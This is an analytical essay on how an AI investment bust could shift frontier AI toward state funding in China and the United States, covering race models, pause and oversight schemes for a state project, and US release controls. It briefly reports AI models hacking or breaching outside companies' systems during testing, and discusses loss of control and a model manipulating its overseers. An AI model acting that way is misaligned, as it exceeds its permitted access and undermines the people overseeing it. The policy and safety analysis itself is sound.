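Part of the case for a state takeover is that a bust would make data centres cheap enough for governments to buy. Chinese local governments have been building and financing these centres for years, and many are already partly idle. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) counts more than 500 AI computing centres in operation by June 2026 and cites an industry estimate that they use about 30% of their computing power on average. Officials are judged on how much they invest and how many racks they install, while AI companies care about the speed and price of the chips.

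On 16 October, while visiting a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, President Xi Jinping warned against industries in which everyone rushes in and then scatters. In the Taiwanese news report *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲*, 曾 (2026) calls such a public warning rare. On 25 November, *Study Times*, the journal of the Communist Party's main training school, criticised local governments for buying chips without first finding out what customers needed, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). Many of the chips were too weak for large language models, so China had a surplus of ordinary computing power and a shortage of the advanced kind.

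The amount of idle capacity is in dispute. *Study Times* gave a rack occupancy rate of 71.4%, but an occupied rack may hold chips that do little work, so this figure is compatible with the 30% estimate. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) rejects the common belief that China's data centres are empty. It tracks more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts and finds that the largest tenant alone leases a fifth of the national total. These figures cover the whole data-centre market, though, so heavy use of commercial sites near Beijing could mask unused servers owned by county governments.

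Public ownership has not turned idle data centres into frontier laboratories. A training run needs thousands of fast chips working closely together, so cheap access to slower chips in scattered places is a poor substitute. If a bust idled the best data centres, those of Alibaba or ByteDance, Beijing would have more useful computing capacity, though the yearly costs of frontier work would remain.

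China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), has cited projections of about 4 trillion yuan of direct investment in the national computing network between 2026 and 2030. That averages 800 billion yuan a year, close to the 932 billion yuan that Rhodium expects companies to invest in 2026. The two totals probably overlap, so the projection is weak evidence of new state money, but it suggests that officials want construction to continue, with better planning.

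### A race to AGI or useful AI everywhere?

How Beijing would use its money after a bust depends on what it wants from AI. Official Chinese plans mostly describe spreading AI through the economy, not the race to AGI that American advocates of a national AGI effort often assume. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) explains that the recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, adopt an "AI+" initiative to put AI into every sector. The stated purpose is to raise productivity and modernise the country. In Inner Mongolia, Xi similarly called for closer ties between the digital and the "real" economy and for turning computing power into economic development, according to the state broadcaster's commentary on the visit, *时政微观察丨内蒙古之行，总书记考察算力产业有何深意？* (央视新闻, 2026).

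In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian uses more than 6,000 records of generative AI models that companies had filed with regulators by November 2025 to test whether China's AI development is a rapid, state-led push. She finds many companies competing without a central plan. Companies must file any public-facing model before launch, so the registry is good evidence of what they sell. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because thousands of customer-service tools would outnumber a few very expensive training runs whatever the government's priorities were.

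Other evidence suggests a more ambitious aim. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) interprets that goal to include the performance of models as well as their adoption. In August 2025 the NDRC warned against disorderly competition but also promised more help for private "dark horses", which Fortune (2025) took as a reference to start-ups like DeepSeek. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI. The national AI fund invested in DeepSeek the following month.

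The government may not share Liang's ambition. A state fund might buy into DeepSeek because it wants cheap open models for Chinese factories, a domestic customer for Chinese chips, or some influence over a company whose technology has military uses. The chip spending is also ambiguous, because China needs advanced processors both to train AGI and to run ordinary AI without relying on American suppliers. The government's aim would become clear only if private investors left. It would then have to fund large training runs itself if it wanted AGI, but could keep improving and distributing existing models if it mainly wanted useful AI. On present evidence, it is more likely to focus on useful AI, which fits both the official plans and the way Beijing has divided its money. The plans do not rule out pursuing AGI, however, and China could do so through one or two favoured laboratories without announcing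 a national programme.

### If the United States slowed down

Chinese leaders have often increased spending after a shock from abroad. Wang links the Big Fund's second phase to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and its third phase to ChatGPT. The national AI fund came days after American export controls. The timing suggests a link, but AlphaGo's most famous victory came in 2016, three years before the second phase. By 2019 the United States had also restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei, which gave China a more direct reason to invest in chips.

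If China's chip programme is mainly a response to export controls, a slowdown at OpenAI or Anthropic would not end it. Washington could keep the controls after a bust, and Chinese manufacturers would still want domestic processors. Spending on applications should also continue, since it is meant to increase domestic growth. Chatham House expects that China would win foreign customers from weakened American firms, which would give Beijing another reason to keep improving cheap models.

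Frontier training is more exposed to a bust. A laboratory that follows a leader can see which methods work and avoid paying for many failed experiments. Without new American models to follow, DeepSeek and its rivals would have to run more experiments themselves, and their founders already complain about the cost. Officials could also no longer argue that China must spend more to avoid falling further behind.

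Some effects of a bust would encourage China to keep funding frontier AI. If American companies stopped building data centres, Nvidia would have spare chips to sell. Chinese firms are short of chips, so training in China could become cheaper if Washington allowed the sales. Leaders in Beijing might also see a rare chance to overtake the United States. China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* quotes a Chinese commentator, Cheng, who argues that state control of credit is among the country's most important advantages in AI. That advantage would be greatest when foreign investors had become unwilling to fund AI.

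Officials in Beijing, like those in Washington, would have more reason to continue if investors had left because AI was unprofitable than if the models had stopped improving. Another funding round like DeepSeek's would cost about 100 billion yuan, less than a third of what Beijing committed to the latest phase of the Big Fund. China could afford that much for a few laboratories. Building on the scale that American companies reached before a bust would cost many times more, and Chinese officials would have less reason to attempt it because the Americans would no longer be pulling ahead.

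## Would state-led development be safer and easier to oversee?

A government that paid for frontier AI after a bust could decide how fast the work went, who saw the results and when to stop. Whether the work became safer would depend on how officials used this control and whether anyone outside the government could check them.

Much of the case for a state project is that it would avoid competition between companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. A single national project would have no domestic rivals and no quarterly revenue to protect.

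### Fewer developers, less racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this competition mathematically. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. A catastrophe hurts every firm, regardless of which one causes it.

In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until their number passes a critical point, after which they expect to lose by achieving it but race anyway. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that quit would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

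Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers risk when the number of firms is below the critical number, because richer firms can spend on safety as well as new capabilities, but raises risk when the number is above it. The table applies these results to a bust. "Few" and "many" mean below and above the critical number, and risk means the chance of catastrophe if someone achieves AGI.

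| Change after a bust | Arrival of AGI | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer firms share the same total resources | Later | Lower |
| Few firms, each poorer | Later | Higher |
| Many firms, each poorer | Later | Lower |
| Few firms, each with new state money | Sooner | Lower |
| Many firms, each with new state money | Sooner | Higher |

A bust would probably leave fewer firms, each with less money. If only a few survived, the smaller number of competitors would reduce the risk but the shortage of money would raise it, so state funding could help. In a crowded industry, the same funding would do harm. The number of firms at which funding becomes harmful depends on things nobody can observe directly, such as the value of winning, so officials could not be sure whether funding would help or harm.

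Several of the model's assumptions also don't hold for a state. A firm has to work with the resources it has, but a government that fell behind could raise taxes or borrow. It could also remove competitors by law. The prize is different too, because officials may fear a rival's victory more than they value their own. The model does support a public project that puts safety first, since private competitors would respond by slowing down, but they would not slow down in response to a project meant to beat China.

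Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the gain from ending a race. The paper covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The danger in any month is

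(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, *v* is the speed of progress, *k* is the danger that each unit of progress adds, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later capability level by almost two-thirds. Going slower therefore helps if safety research continues. If it stops, the extra months mostly add exposure.

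The same model gives a rough idea of what a bust would do to the pace. Suppose that a fraction *c* of research computing survives and then doubles every six months, as Gan assumes it would have done anyway. The takeoff period then lasts *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83/√*c*

Losing half the computing lengthens the period from 18 months to only about 22. If computing also stopped growing, Gan's assumptions would imply about 45 months. Most of the delay would occur because computing stopped growing, so state money that restored the growth would remove most of the delay.

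A single American project would have good reason to choose a slower pace if it had no serious foreign rival, but if it had one, the contest would continue between two governments.

### Guarding the project and stopping it

State involvement could improve security even if it did not end the race. Aschenbrenner claims that only a government can protect model weights, and a RAND study cited in Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* lends this some support. After a bust, companies short of cash might cut their security budgets, which would make theft easier. But a government can help guard a laboratory without owning it, and ownership would not guarantee security. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and a single project would give spies a single target.

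A public project wouldn't need quarterly revenue, but it would depend on annual appropriations, so its managers would still need results to show Congress. They might need them quickly after a crash that had made AI look wasteful.

The power to stop is a larger advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a central project could apply one set of thresholds for pausing, without fear that a less cautious company would profit by ignoring them. Under her plan, any technical staff member who suspected imminent danger could halt a training run. A designated colleague, kept away from the model so that it could not manipulate them, would carry out the order. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the final decision left to a civilian board of technical experts. The president could also order a halt.

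The project would also have fixed checkpoints before and after the main phase of training, before staff used a model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptably low. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before work continued. The nearest precedent is nuclear regulation, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

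Congress would have to give the board legal authority, and a later Congress could take it away. The plan would be tested most if the board halted development for a year while Chinese laboratories continued. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. The plan would protect well against a careless project, but less well against a government that knowingly takes the risk.

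### Secrecy and the foreign race

Staff inside a secret project would often be the only people able to warn others of a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for dissent, in which a representative could argue an employee's case to keep the employee anonymous. She also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

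Companies keep secrets too, but their employees can talk to reporters at less risk. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An employee who disclosed the same facts about a classified project could go to prison. Congressional committees can oversee classified work, but they would depend heavily on what project officials told them.

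Secrecy could also make the race with other countries harder to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rivals in a race where progress raises the risk of a disaster that ruins both. Beyond a certain level of risk, each would prefer to stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a definite limit. But both may keep racing until disaster if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or has little trust that the other is rational. The model is about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh note that it may also apply to the United States and China. Pausing a secret American project might achieve little because Beijing would not know about it.

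State control has the advantage that governments, unlike companies, can sign treaties. Inspectors might also find a few large government sites easier to watch than an industry spread over hundreds of sites. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop ways to verify an agreement, including controls built into AI chips. But the project would have to start this work early and let outsiders see some of what it was doing, which its security staff would probably resist.

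Some critics of Aschenbrenner argue that the language of national security helps create the race he predicts. Officials who believe their country's survival depends on being first will see emergency spending as necessary and mutual restraint as dangerous. Their counterparts abroad notice and respond in kind. Aschenbrenner's essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. The critics point to the 1940s, when plans for international control of atomic energy gave way to national rivalry. Governments cooperated better on the ozone hole, which they came to treat as a threat to everyone.

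The argument is persuasive about how a project's founders might limit their own choices, but it can overstate the effect of language. China and the United States were competing over chips years before Aschenbrenner wrote, and Cold War governments that saw nuclear weapons as vital to national security still agreed to limit them. A RAND model suggests that incentives in the international race will continue to favour acceleration, mainly because of the perceived benefits of moving first. If so, gentler language alone would not end the race.

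### Owner, customer and regulator

A government that owned the leading laboratory would have to regulate itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the nuclear industry and policed its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because the two jobs conflicted. The separate board and audit team that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes are meant to avoid the same problem, but they would still belong to the project. Partial ownership could create a milder conflict, since a government with shares in OpenAI would profit from approving its models.

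The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how military aims would affect safety rules. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

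State ownership would remove one of the few outside checks on military use. Anthropic, as a private company, could refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue. If the head of a government laboratory resigned in protest, the government would still have the model. Defenders of the Pentagon's position can reply that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. That is a good reason for Congress to set the limits in law, and those limits would also apply to a public project.

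Control of a very capable AI system would also concentrate power in the executive branch. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for attempts by insiders to seize power. A few private owners with the same technology would be dangerous too, but a government could use the courts and the police against them. Restraining a president who controlled the project would be much harder.

### How Washington has used its power

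The US government gained a good deal of control over frontier AI in 2026 without owning a lab. An executive order of 2 June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would share their most advanced models with officials before release. Just Security notes that the order disclaimed mandatory licensing and cited no statute that would authorize it.

Ten days later the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market, according to Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Commerce Department used export controls to do this, and the models returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users whom officials had vetted. RANE (2026) reports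 that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default.

These cases are strong evidence that Washington can stop a release quickly, but weaker evidence that it would stop dangerous development, because the controls restricted access to finished models and left companies free to train the next ones. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a critic called the system "arbitrary" and suspected that the administration was using it to punish Anthropic. Officials may also have had a real security concern, but without published criteria, outsiders could not tell which motive mattered more.

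The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August and declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, 2026). In September, groups as politically different as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen asked the president to release it. They accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but not the standards and structure of the process (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could favour them over smaller laboratories. If officials would not publish the rules for testing private models, they would be unlikely to publish more about the government's own models.

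On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, such an accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by speeding up. The outside evaluations could still make each AI model somewhat safer. The White House brought together the heads of the leading laboratories and did not ask them to slow down, which suggests that a state project may not be slower either.

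### What China's controls cover

The Chinese government already has more control over AI products than Washington does. The James Madison Institute describes this control as a veto over which products citizens can use and what those products may output. Rules from 2023 require registration and require the output of public-facing models to respect "core socialist values". Those rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a laboratory that trained and used a dangerous model internally.

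China's guidance covers more of the frontier risks than its product rules do. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies issued in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. However, the framework is advisory and sets no binding thresholds for halting a training run. State influence over laboratories such as DeepSeek, in which the national AI fund holds shares with voting rights, could let officials enforce such thresholds privately, but it also gives officials an interest in the laboratories' success.

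There is some evidence that governments in general rank safety lower than other groups do. Governments, companies, researchers and others sent more than 1,500 written submissions before an international dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many of those governments have little AI industry of their own, so the result is only a rough guide to priorities in Washington or Beijing.

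### A chance to restrict AI?

A bust would also change who could influence AI policy. Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with organisers planning a movement against AI companies, argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that campaigners should prepare for one now, because executives would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. Ellen would rather act then than wait for an AI disaster, when the systems might already be powerful and many people might have died.

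Ellen concedes that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. Campaigners who agree therefore favour restrictions that people can support without believing in AGI, such as limits on computing power, rules against scraping data, protection for workers and liability for harmful products. Artists, environmentalists and privacy groups could back these for their own reasons. Ellen also admits that a crash would leave researchers with cheap computing for at least three years, and they could use it to invent more efficient kinds of AI. Restrictions would have to come quickly, while the industry was still weak.

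In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, fears that if policymakers decide a bubble has burst, they may dismiss the experts who warn about advanced AI, even though the technology is still advancing. Those experts have earned their credibility by predicting fast progress. Rules against catastrophic risks would suffer most because the case for them depends on expecting very capable systems. Populist measures against the industry would become more attractive. Leicht advises advocates to keep quiet for a while after a crash, since arguing that they were right would only remind people of their old predictions.

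The two could both be right, because they describe different policies. A crash could help pass laws on data and liability while making it harder to pass rules on loss of control. Leicht's fear was better founded when he wrote, soon after GPT-5 had disappointed many people in 2025. Nolan (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all since disclosed that their models breached other companies' systems during safety testing. Advocates can now point to incidents as well as forecasts, and a crash would not change the fact that those incidents happened.

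A state takeover would make many of Ellen's restrictions less useful. Product liability puts pressure on companies through the threat of lawsuits, but US law limits suits against the government and shields contractors from some claims over designs that officials approved. Congress could still write conditions into the budget of a state project. Campaigners would then have to persuade the committees that fund it, whose members might know far more about what the models could do than they were allowed to say in public.
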